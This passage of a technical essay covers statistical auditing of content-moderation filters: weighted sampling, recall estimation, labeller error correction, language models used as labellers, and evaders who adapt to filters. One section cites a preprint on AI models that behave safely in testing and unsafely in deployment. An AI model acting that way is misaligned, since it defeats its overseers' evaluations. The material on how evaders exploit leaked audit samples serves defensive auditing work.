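The chance of picking a post on any one draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect that chance, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The floor, ε, is a small positive number that keeps every viewed post eligible, even if the models score it as harmless. Posts that have no score yet get a substitute, such as the day's median score.

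The floor is essential because reweighting can't represent an item that had no chance of selection. Leipus points out that many platforms send only their highest-risk items to reviewers. The labels from such a queue provide no information about items below the cutoff, where an evader would want a post to land.

Dobi and colleagues estimate prevalence by dividing each sampled post's views by its draw probability, adding up the results for the violating posts, and dividing that total by the same sum over all sampled posts. When both exponents are 1, the views cancel, and each draw has a weight proportional to 1 ÷ (score + ε).

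Suppose a sample has 1,000 draws and ε is small enough to ignore. Half of the draws have a score of 0.5, and 50 of those are violating. The other half have a score of 0.01, and one of those is violating. High-score draws count 2 each and low-score draws count 100 each, so

prevalence = (50 × 2 + 1 × 100) ÷ (500 × 2 + 500 × 100) = 200 ÷ 51,000 = 0.39%

Without the weights, the estimate would be 5.1%. With them, the single low-score violation contributes as much as the fifty high-score ones combined, so missing it would halve the estimate.

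Pinterest uses a figure called effective sample size to watch for uneven weights. If draw *i* counts for a_i, the effective sample size is

(Σ a_i)² ÷ Σ a_i²

When all draws count equally, this equals the actual number of draws. In the example, it is 51,000² ÷ 5,002,000, or about 520 for 1,000 draws.

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, samples that used risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples of the same size that used only views. The number of labels needed doesn't fall by the same factor, because the additional violations are mostly high-score ones that count for little. A simulation by Dobi and colleagues shows how far this can go. They created 300,000 artificial posts, 0.5% of them violating, and drew samples of 10,000 with different values of γ:

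- Raising γ from 0 to 1 raised the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Simple arithmetic puts that at the equivalent of more than three times as many labels.
- Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the draws.
- At 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few draws with enormous weights dominated every estimate.

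Their advice is to use the smallest γ that yields enough violating posts.

As with strata, bad scores make the estimate less precise but still valid. When Dobi and colleagues made the artificial risk scores much less informative, the interval became 63% wider, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. The effective sample size hardly changed despite this loss of precision, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violating posts in each sample. When it updates the risk models, it draws samples with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within their uncertainty.

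In Leipus's simulations, by contrast, targeted sampling sometimes produced a biased estimate when the classifier's error rates or thresholds poorly matched the true prevalence. Those simulations cover a full moderation pipeline in which both the classifier and the human moderators make mistakes. Reweighting corrects for unequal chances of selection but can't fix wrong labels, whether they come from a moderator or from the language model that labels Pinterest's samples.

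The method also has to run on a stream of posts too large to sort and store in full. For each post, Pinterest's software picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) ÷ weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. Posts with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be sampled. The cutoff between kept and discarded posts also gives a good approximation of each post's inclusion probability.

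To estimate recall instead of prevalence, an auditor could draw only from passed items and set ν to 0, so that views have no effect. With *m* draws, each miss found counts as 1 ÷ (*m* × draw probability) misses. For example, with 5,000 draws, a miss with a 1-in-200,000 chance of being picked on each draw counts as 40 misses, and one with a 1-in-2,000,000 chance counts as 400. The sum of these counts is the estimated number of misses, which goes into the recall formula as before.

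### Testing one filter against another

A second filter can also stand in for the search through passed items. Call the filter under test A and the second one B, and suppose B has checked all the traffic, including what A removed. The auditor labels a sample of the items that B flagged, discards B's false alarms, and looks up how many of the rest A also caught:

recall of A ≈ violating items caught by both ÷ violating items caught by B

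Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and seeing what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose B flags 2,100 items in the running example, of which 2,000 are violating, and A also removed 1,800 of those 2,000. A's estimated recall is then 90%. B's own recall is only 20%, but this doesn't bias the estimate if the violating items B catches are typical of all violating items. Labeling about 400 of the 2,100 flagged items would supply the 384 violating items needed to estimate recall to within 3 points, compared with 38,800 labels for a random sample of all traffic.

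The saving is so large because nearly everything the auditor reads is violating. It is roughly B's precision divided by the prevalence of violating items, here 95% ÷ 0.99%, or a factor of 96. If only one item in a thousand were violating, the factor could approach 1,000.

Bommannavar, Kolcz and Rajaraman (2014) claim the same maximum saving in *Recall estimation for rare topic retrieval from large corpuses*. They used pairs of classifiers to measure how much of the social media discussion of a topic a classifier finds. They tested keyword filters and more complex models and report that, under reasonable conditions, the estimates came within 0.10 of the true recall and within 15% of it in relative terms, often closer. For a filter with 90% recall, an estimate within 0.10 could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. That is no more precise than the exact interval from 5,000 random labels in the previous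 section, but it needs far fewer labels.

The method needs what Bommannavar and colleagues call "sufficiently independent" classifiers. Another Twitter paper, *Large-scale high-precision topic modeling on twitter* (2014), cites their work under an earlier title that includes the phrase "conditionally independent classifiers". Among violating items, A must be equally likely to catch an item whether or not B catches it. This condition fails if the filters tend to miss the same violating items, but not if they both pass harmless ones.

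Filters often do. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 violating items are plainly worded and 2,000 use coded language:

| | Plain | Coded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating items | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught by A | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Caught by B | 3,200 | 100 | 3,300 |
| Caught by both | 3,200 | 50 | 3,250 |

A's true recall is 90%, but the estimate is 3,250 ÷ 3,300, or 98.5%. At that recall, A would have missed about 140 items, but it missed 1,000. B's catches are almost all plain items, so they hardly test A on the coded ones.

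The size of the error follows from how likely each filter is to catch each violating item. Write *a* and *b* for those chances:

estimated recall = true recall + Cov(a, b) ÷ average of b

When items that are easy for one filter tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too high. Two text classifiers trained on similar examples will probably have this problem. The covariance can also be negative, for instance if B's developer trained it specifically on the kinds of items A misses. If B caught 5% of the plain items and 40% of the coded ones, the estimate would be 67%, far below the true 90%.

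Labelling more of B's catches only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The auditor also can't use those catches to check the independence assumption, because they never include items that both filters miss. Two filters that rely on different evidence, such as the wording of a post and the history of the account, are more likely to be independent. The Twitter results may also be too encouraging for content filters, because people who tweet about a topic rarely try to hide it.

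An auditor who doubts the assumption can still use B to define strata. In the coded-language example, B flags only 50 of the 1,000 items that A missed, so putting the items it flags in a separate stratum would save at most about 5% of the labels. The estimate would still average close to 90%, because the auditor would also sample the passed items that B didn't flag.

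## The assumptions the estimate rests on

Comparing two filters gives a sound estimate only if they tend to miss different things. An estimate from a random sample doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does depend on six others.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Effect on estimated recall | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of eligible items is complete | Posts that users delete within hours never reach the list | Too high if misses are absent, too low if catches are | Whoever keeps the logs |
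| Every item has a known, non-zero chance of selection | Reviewers see only high-score items | Too high if the excluded items include misses | Whoever draws the sample |
| The labels are correct | The labeller flags one harmless post in 1,000 | Too low, or too high if the labeller overlooks misses | Labellers |
| The filter treats sampled items like all others | The platform rechecks sampled posts with a newer filter | Too high | The filter's owner |
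| Nobody chose or changed the filter in the light of the sample | The developer keeps whichever version scores best on it | Too high | The developer or owner |
| Later traffic resembles the sampled traffic | More violations arrive in languages the filter handles badly | Usually too high | Users, especially evaders |

The last assumption matters only to someone who uses the figure as a forecast.

### How the assumptions fail

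Suppose evaders in the running example delete their posts after a few hours, and the auditor samples at midnight from whatever is still online. If half of the 1,000 misses are gone by then, the auditor will estimate recall at about 94.7% instead of 90%. Recall can also look too low if the platform keeps no record of posts that the filter blocks at upload, because those catches drop out of the total.

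The estimate also depends on a standard for deciding which items the filter should catch. Wei and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "accuracy" but doesn't specify which dataset to use or how to judge the items in it. The Act covers both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own terms, so two honest auditors of the same filter could label the same post differently.

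The assumed chance of selection can be wrong without anyone noticing. If the sampling software crashes during the busiest hour, items the filter passed in that hour have no chance of selection, but the auditor will weight the sample as if they had one. If evaders prefer busy hours, the auditor will underestimate elusion and overestimate recall.

A platform can also treat sampled items differently by accident. Suppose it didn't store the filter's original verdicts, so the auditor runs the sampled posts through the current version, which catches 300 of the 1,000 items that the old version missed. The estimate will average 93%. That is the new filter's recall on old posts, but users saw what the old filter let through, so the auditor needs the original verdicts.

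A developer who compares twenty versions of a filter on one sample will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck, so that version's score overstates its recall even if nobody meant to cheat.

Traffic can change without any evasion. Suppose the filter catches 95% of violating items in English and 70% of those in other languages. With 8,000 violating items in English and 2,000 in other languages, its recall is 90%. If the split is even next month, the same filter's recall falls to 82.5%.

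### What random selection secures

Random selection directly guarantees only that each item's chance of being selected is known, and only if the auditor controls the draw. This is still valuable because the auditor then doesn't have to assume that violations follow any particular pattern.

The estimate also assumes that the sampled items got no special treatment and that nobody tuned the filter to them. The auditor can secure both assumptions by drawing the sample after the filter has logged its verdicts, using random numbers that nobody could have predicted. This works only for the first use of the sample, and only if the platform hands over the original logs.

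The other assumptions depend on how people behave, no matter how the auditor draws the sample. A platform can leave items off the list, labellers can make mistakes, and users can change what they post. A larger sample doesn't fix any of these problems.

### Why user reports and appeals can't replace the sample

Platforms already have large collections of user reports, which point to posts the filter passed, and appeals, which point to posts it removed. People choose what to report or appeal, so nobody knows any item's chance of entering these collections. Leipus notes that when those chances are unknown, or depend on unobserved traits, a raw average doesn't represent the population.

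In the running example, suppose that half of the 1,000 misses are harassment, which victims report 40% of the time, and half are posts that readers went looking for, which somebody reports 1% of the time. The platform receives 205 valid reports. The next month there are only 100 harassment misses but 1,500 of the other kind, and the platform receives 55 valid reports. Reports have fallen by nearly three quarters while misses have risen by 60%. If catches stay at 9,000, recall has dropped from 90% to 85%, though anyone judging by the reports would think it had greatly improved.

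Valid reports establish a minimum number of misses. With 205 valid reports, recall can be at most 97.8%. To estimate recall itself, the auditor would need the reporting rate for each kind of violation, and finding those rates requires a random sample of passed items. Dobi and colleagues add that rare kinds of violation have too few reports even to follow a trend.

Appeals contain no misses, so at best they could help to estimate precision, and they distort that too. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts wrongly and 9,000 rightly, and users appeal 30% of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones. That makes 300 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones. An auditor who treated the appeals as a random sample of removals would estimate precision at 60%, when it is 90%.

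An auditor can still use reports to direct the search, by making reported posts a separate stratum and sampling the unreported ones as well.

### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Suppose a share θ of the items in some group is violating. The labeller, human or machine, correctly labels a share *r* of the violating items, which is the labeller's own recall. It also wrongly labels a share *f* of the harmless items as violating, which is its false positive rate. The violating items contribute r·θ to the measured figure, and the harmless ones contribute f·(1 − θ):

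measured prevalence = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

Dobi and colleagues consider a labeller with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, applied to content where the true prevalence of violations is 0.1%. Among a million items, it finds 900 of the 1,000 violating ones and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, 90% above the true value, even though the labeller classifies 99.9% of all items correctly.

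The relative error is approximately

f ÷ θ − (1 − r + f)

A labeller that overlooks violations can lower the measured prevalence by at most a fraction 1 − r, here a tenth. The relative error from false positives has no such limit, because it grows as violations get rarer. At a true prevalence of 0.01%, the same labeller would measure 0.109%, nearly eleven times the true value. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to keep false positives as low as possible, subject to a minimum recall.

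The passed items in the running example have this prevalence of 0.1%. If the auditor knows the number of catches but uses this labeller for the passed items, the estimate of misses will average 1,899 instead of 1,000. Recall will then appear to be 9,000 ÷ 10,899, or about 83%, when it is 90%.

The same labeller undercounts violations among removed items, because most of those items are violating. Its false positives and missed violations cancel out when prevalence equals f ÷ (1 − r + f), here about 1%. Above that level, the measured prevalence is too low. Among the 10,000 removed items, the labeller would confirm 8,101 violations instead of 9,000. Using it for both groups would lower the recall estimate to 81%.

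A labeller that overlooks violations can make recall look too high. If the labeller has no false positives and overlooks the same share of the violations the filter caught as of those it missed, the errors cancel and the estimate is right. But the missed violations are probably harder to recognize, since one classifier has already failed to detect them. If true recall is 90%, a labeller with no false positives that recognizes 95% of the caught violations and 60% of the missed ones would give an estimate of 93.4%.

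People make this mistake too, especially when violations are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

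A majority vote of up to seven students raised the miss rate at 10%. If each labeller is right with probability *p*, and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than *p* when *p* is below one half. Voting helped in nearly all the other conditions, where individuals were usually right.

The students weren't content moderators, but violations can be a hundred times rarer in an auditor's queue of passed items than in theirs. If labellers overlooked half of the misses in the running example and made no other errors, the estimate would be 94.7%. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues found that workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice items with feedback were cancerous, even though only 20% of the unlabelled images were. An auditor could give labellers similar practice with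 known violating posts. Those posts would also give a rough measure of *r*, though probably an optimistic one, because known violations tend to be easier to spot.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the auditor knows *r* and *f*, solving the equation above for θ removes the bias. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

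In the running example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives back the true 0.1%, and recall returns to 90%.

In practice the auditor has to estimate both rates by comparing the labeller with experts. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected figure:

Var(θ) ≈ [Var(measured) + θ² × Var(r) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f)] ÷ (r − f)²

When θ is tiny, uncertainty about *r* hardly matters, but uncertainty about *f* carries over almost fully into the corrected estimate. Suppose experts check 5,000 harmless posts and find that the labeller wrongly flagged five. The estimate of *f* is then 0.1%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.23%. The corrected recall is about 84% at the lower end of that interval. At the upper end, *f* exceeds the measured prevalence, so the corrected number of misses is negative and recall comes out above 100%. The 5,000 checks therefore rule out very few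 recall values above 84%.

Smaller checks can fail completely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether language models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. When it applied the correction to a film catalogue, the estimate of one error rate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and monitors both error rates. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. In the running example, *f* is more than half of measured prevalence, so the auditor can't safely ignore the error, but correcting it would take substantial resources.

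The denominator, r − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J before trusting any corrected figure, because the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The paper also shows that error rates borrowed from other material can mislead. One language model graded two other models' answers to the same set of biology questions, and its J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison that reused one model's error rates for the other, the corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

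*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction stays valid when prevalence differs between the calibration data and the data under study, as long as *r* and *f* are the same in both. That condition is doubtful for a filter audit if the rates come from items the filter removed. Violations are probably easier to recognize among removed items than among passed ones, so the labeller's recall on the removed items would overstate its recall on the passed items.

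### Language models as labellers

Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with language models cut Pinterest's costs by a factor of more than ten and the delay by a factor of about 15, which made daily measurement possible. They compared several models with a single trained human reviewer, using posts that experts had already judged. In one policy area, the recall of Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 points below the reviewer's, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points above. A majority vote of three models had recall 5 points below the reviewer's and a false positive rate 2.7 points lower. Switching models can therefore change a platform's measured prevalence even when its content stays the same.

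Such comparisons can help choose a labeller, but they don't supply the rates for the correction. If the vote's false positive rate was 2.7 points lower than the reviewer's, the reviewer's must have been at least 2.7%. In live traffic with 0.1% prevalence, a labeller with that rate would flag about 27 harmless posts for every violating one. The expert-judged set probably contained far more borderline posts than live traffic does.

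Pinterest checks its model against human reviewers in two ways. Before launching a metric, it compares the model's measured prevalence with the majority vote of three reviewers. After launch, it sends reviewers a random subsample of each day's items, drawn with the same known probabilities as the main sample. Error rates calculated from this subsample with the same weights apply to the traffic the metric describes. For example, if the model makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, the weighted rates will reflect that.

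The people who check the labels should decide before they see the model's label. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the model's label, which the paper acknowledges biases labellers towards it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which tests a classifier on 1,200 human-labelled reports of AI incidents, had the labeller record a judgement first so that the classifier's mistakes would not carry over into the reference labels. A check also has to count false positives and false negatives separately, because they can offset each other. The labelling model in the recommender study made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and left its overall figure only 4 points too low.

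Independent checking of the labels matters most when the filter and the labeller are similar models, because a post that an evader wrote to get past the filter may also get past the labeller.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

An auditor with a random human-labelled subsample can also skip the error rates and correct the machine's average directly. This is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. For passed items, the estimate is

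elusion = share of all passed items the machine flags − average of (machine label − human label) in the subsample

where a label is 1 for violating and 0 for harmless. Suppose the machine reads all million passed items and flags 0.19% of them. In a random subsample of 5,000, it flags nine and people find five violations. The average difference is 4 ÷ 5,000, or 0.08%, so the estimate of elusion is 0.11% and the estimate of recall is about 89%.

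*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is right on average however inaccurate the machine is, provided that the items people label are chosen at random. A variant called PPI++ multiplies the machine's contribution to the estimate by a factor λ, chosen to minimize the variance. If the machine is useless, the best λ is zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels.

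The benefit depends heavily on false positives. The entries below follow from Chen and colleagues' variance formulas, applied to the running example. They assume that the machine labels every passed item with a recall of 90%, that people label a random 5,000 of them, and that the auditor knows the best λ. Each entry is the number of random human labels that would give an equally precise estimate without the machine.

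| Method | Machine's f = 0.1% | Machine's f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3,700 | 21,300 |
| PPI | 4,500 | 25,000 |
| PPI++ | 8,700 | 26,300 |

With the higher false positive rate, two of the three methods do worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They tested seven language models as judges, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat the human labels alone, although a judge was accurate enough on another benchmark.

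Published savings in human labels often come from data in which the two outcomes are about equally common. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) reports a simulation with a true rate of 55%, in which 500 human labels and 1,000 machine labels were worth about 1,100 human labels when the correlation between machine and human labels was 0.9. A labeller with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a correlation of 0.90 with the truth when half the items are violating, but only 0.65 when one in a thousand is.

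The usual confidence intervals for these methods are also unreliable when violations are rare. With the better machine in the table, the auditor should expect only one disagreement between machine and human labels in 5,000 items. There is a 37% chance of finding none, in which case the standard formula implies that the machine makes no errors. By the rule of three, the machine could still have missed 600 violations among the million passed items, so recall could be as low as 85%.

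Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, measured how often such intervals fail on real data. They estimated the fraud rate in 142,404 credit card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent, using labels on 2.5% of the transactions. With PPI or plain uniform sampling, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time. With three methods that also used a model to select transactions for labelling, favouring those with uncertain predictions, the figures were only 63%, 65% and 82%.

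The researchers suspect that the cause was a small group of frauds that the model scored as harmless. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so these methods could rarely select them. In a filter audit, failing to sample such items would make recall look both higher and more certain than it is.

An auditor can instead use the machine's labels only to define strata. With the worse machine in the table, people could check all 1,899 flagged items and use the remaining 3,101 labels on a sample of the unflagged ones. The resulting estimate would be as precise as one from 31,000 random labels. However, the sample would probably contain none of the 100 misses among the unflagged items, and the auditor could then claim with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 83%.

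## What happens when evaders learn the sample

When evaders change their traffic after a sample is taken, the sample's recall figure still applies to past traffic but becomes a bad forecast for later traffic. How bad depends partly on what the evaders know about the sample.

### What an evader can learn

Knowing only that an audit takes place helps an evader very little. If the auditor samples at random from all traffic at all times, the evader cannot dodge the audit by avoiding certain kinds of items or by pausing for a particular week.

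Knowing how the auditor draws the sample helps evaders more than knowing which items are in it. If the auditor always samples in the first week of the month, evaders can hold back during that week, and the estimate will be accurate for that week but not for the others. The sampling rule may also leave out some items, such as posts that users delete before a midnight count. If the auditor samples high-scoring items more heavily, evaders can aim for low scores, which leaves the weighted estimate right on average but much less precise.

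An evader who has the sampled items and the filter's verdicts can see which forms of violating content the filter catches. If the owner keeps judging the filter on the same sample, the evader also knows which forms the score covers. Recall on any other form could fall to zero without affecting the score.

The items that the filter missed are the most valuable part of the sample to an evader, because they have already got through. Filters tend to treat near copies alike, so a copy of a missed item will probably get through too. In the running example, a simple random sample of 5,000 passed items contains about five misses, while the stratified sample of the same size contained 81. The methods that save labels therefore also make a leak more damaging. An evader who finds their own violating post labelled harmless in the sample learns that it fooled both the filter and the labeller.

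Keeping all this secret slows evaders down but doesn't stop them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's decisions. Anyone who posts on a platform can check whether the post stays up. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives efficient procedures for learning enough about simple linear filters to attack them, and demonstrates the procedures on real spam data.

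### How far recall falls

Suppose the filter has a recall of R, and a share *a* of violating content then moves to a form that the filter catches at a lower rate, *r*. The new recall is

(1 − a) × R + a × r

In the running example, R is 90%. If 30% of violating content moves to a form that the filter catches 20% of the time, recall falls to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20%, or 69%. The filter now misses 3,100 out of 10,000 violating items, up from 1,000. Rerunning it on the fixed sample still gives a recall of 90%.

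Recall falls by *a* × (*R* − *r*), which is 21 points here. An evader with examples of missed items can push *r* towards zero, which would lower recall towards 63%. The formula also holds if evaders write additional posts instead of changing existing ones, but *a* is then the new form's share of the enlarged total.

The formula assumes that the content that moves was as easy to catch as the rest, but evaders have no reason to change items that already get through. If everything that moves is content the filter used to catch, recall falls to R − a × (1 − r), or 66%.

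The owner gets little warning from the other figures. Accuracy barely changes, as with the keyword filter, and the drop in removals from 10,000 to 7,900 could equally mean that users are breaking the rules less often.

### What the old sample can't settle

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a limit on how well any analysis of the old sample could have predicted the fall in recall. The paper is about AI models that behave safely in testing and unsafely in use, but its mathematics also applies to a filter applied to a new form of violating content.

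Imagine two filters that treat every ordinary item identically and catch 90% of the ordinary violating ones. One of them also catches 90% of the new form, and the other catches 20%. The auditor has one of these filters, doesn't know which, and can sample only the old traffic. Whatever method the auditor uses to estimate recall on the new traffic, its average error for at least one of the two filters will be no smaller than

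(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

In terms of recall, the symbols mean the following:

- *m* is the number of violating items in the old sample.
- ε is the new form's share of violating items in the old traffic.
- δ is its share in the new traffic, the quantity called *a* above.
- L is the difference between the two filters' miss rates on the new form.

In the running example, δ is 0.3 and L is 0.7. Suppose one in 10,000 violating items already had the new form, and the auditor labelled 384 violating items, enough to estimate the old recall to within 3 points. The average error is then at least 0.0525 × 0.962, or about 5 points. With 10,000 violating items, the lower bound would still be 1.9 points, and finding that many would take about a million labels.

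There is a 96% chance that none of the 384 sampled items has the new form, and in that case the sample looks the same whichever filter the auditor has. True recall on the new traffic is 90% with one filter and 69% with the other, so the best compromise estimate, 79.5%, is off by 10.5 points either way. That error is twice the bound at ε = 0, so the bound is conservative.

The result depends on the auditor never seeing the new traffic and drawing independent random samples from the old. Srivastava also assumes that any single item in the new form would distinguish the two filters. Here it often wouldn't, but that only makes the auditor's task harder, so the bound still holds. The theorem covers the worse of two hypothetical filters, and Srivastava notes that it doesn't imply typical trained models behave this way. A later proof in the preprint contains an abandoned calculation, but this bound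 rests on a standard statistical argument.

If an auditor can send the filter test items of their own choosing, Srivastava's bound is (εL ÷ 4) × (1 − mε), which is less than 0.002 points with the same numbers and so rules out almost nothing. The bound is this small because the proof uses a hidden form that stays as rare in use as it was in testing. The auditor may still fail to think of the form that evaders have chosen.

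### Misses that a new sample can overlook

A fresh random sample includes the new form in proportion to its share of current traffic. But the auditor may still overlook the new misses if they fall in a thinly sampled stratum. The next section covers how to draw such a sample while evaders watch.

Suppose the auditor divides the million passed items into two strata, 100,000 with high scores and 900,000 with low ones. The classifier that produces the scores probably learned from many of the same examples as the filter, so content that gets past the filter will tend to get low scores too. This can happen even if the evaders don't know about the strata. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 misses are now among the low-score items, a rate of one in a thousand.

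If the auditor labels 50 low-score items, the chance of finding no misses is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. When none are found, the variance formula gives zero for that stratum, as in the earlier stratified example. With a correct count of 100 misses among the high-score items, estimated recall is 9,000 ÷ 9,100, or 98.9%. The interval around this estimate reflects uncertainty about the high-score items only.

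The other 5% of the time, the auditor will usually find one miss. That miss counts as 18,000 in the estimate, so estimated recall drops to 33%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but nearly every audit gets it badly wrong, usually by making the filter look better than it is. By the rule of three, an auditor who finds no misses in 50 labels can say only that the stratum holds fewer than 54,000 of them, so recall could be as low as 14%.

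A pilot of 50 labels is small for 900,000 items, but Wei and colleagues used the same number in each stratum. Without the imaginary violating item they add, an auditor would stop labeling a stratum if its pilot found no violations. Srivastava calculates that when cases occur at a rate of one in a thousand, it takes 2,996 random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Evasion that also fools the labeller

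More labels don't help if the labellers can't recognize the evasive items. After recall falls from 90% to 69%, traffic contains 7,000 ordinary violating items, of which the filter catches 6,300, and 3,000 evasive ones, of which it catches 600. The table shows the recall estimate from a large fresh sample, depending on which evasive items the labellers recognize and assuming they make no other mistakes.

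| Evasive items that labellers recognize | Violating items they count | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 69% |
| Half of the caught ones and half of the missed ones | 8,500 | 77.6% |
| None | 7,000 | 90% |
| All of the caught ones, none of the missed ones | 7,600 | 90.8% |

If labellers recognize none of the evasive items, the fresh sample gives exactly the old figure, so nobody has reason to suspect a change. The last row is even worse and may be more realistic, since the evasive items that the filter caught are probably the less well disguised ones. In that case, recall appears to have risen slightly and violations appear to have fallen by a quarter, when the number of misses has actually tripled.

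The Rogan–Gladen correction would add back far too few misses if the labeller's error rates came from older material, which contains few evasive items.

Labellers do better when they can see something the evader couldn't disguise. For a language model, this is often the model's answer. An evader can make a request look innocent, but the answer has to be useful to them, so a labeller who reads it is more likely to recognize the harm. On a social platform, the account's history or replies from readers who understood the post may help in the same way.

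### How researchers came to model traffic that reacts

Email spam forced researchers to take seriously the problem of senders who adapt to filters. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, complained that researchers treated spam filtering as a static problem, in which tomorrow's messages resemble today's. He showed that real mail changes. In one user's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. Topics came and went. In April 2003, for example, there was a flood of advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". Spammers also altered their messages in response to the filters.

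These changes affect recall differently. An increase in spam leaves recall unchanged if the new spam is like the old, because recall depends only on violating items. A new topic can raise or lower recall, depending on how well the filter handles it. Changes that spammers make in response to the filter nearly always lower recall, because they are meant to get spam through. Fawcett noted that data mining researchers were not used to thinking of their data as something that "will react in turn". He suggested concealing the filter's techniques, deceiving the spammers, or updating the filter faster.

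Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled a spammer's reaction to a filter as a game. They pointed out that methods for handling drift account for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier. In their game, every change to a message has a cost, and getting the message past the filter is worth a fixed amount. The spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would work and makes them only if they cost less than that amount. For example, a spammer won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

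They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from individual words. A second, adversary-aware filter calculated which messages a spammer would have altered and took that into account. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam, with recall worked out from the number of misses:

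| What the spammer may do | Misses, ordinary filter | Recall | Misses, adversary-aware filter | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 80% | – | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 0% | 93 | 81% |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 1% | 94 | 80% |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 15% | 164 | 66% |

On a fixed sample of the original messages, the ordinary filter would have had 80% recall in every row. The adversary-aware filter did well partly because it was given the spammer's possible changes, their costs, and the value of success. The spammer didn't know that the filter accounted for these changes. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume, as this work did, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding to each other in the version with added words, the filter's performance alternated between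 two levels without settling, because the words that worked in one round stopped working in the next and then worked again.

Hardt and colleagues looked for a classifier that would stay accurate even if everybody could read it. In their game, called strategic classification, Jury publishes a classifier and Contestant then changes their input to get a better result. Contestant scores 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, minus a penalty for changing the input, so they will accept any penalty below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Jury knows this and picks the classifier that will be most accurate after Contestant has responded.

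Suppose a filter should remove items that score above 0.5, and evaders can lower an item's score by up to 0.2. Jury could set the threshold at 0.3 instead, so that violating items that originally scored above 0.5 could no longer get through. The filter would then also remove harmless items between 0.3 and 0.5 whose authors haven't lowered their scores.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of a change has a fairly simple structure, such as when each state has a set cost and Contestant's cost of moving is the difference between the two. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best classifier can be computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues also tested their classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers adapted only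 slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

Their goal was accuracy, however. To say something about recall, an auditor would have to apply the same reasoning to violating items alone.

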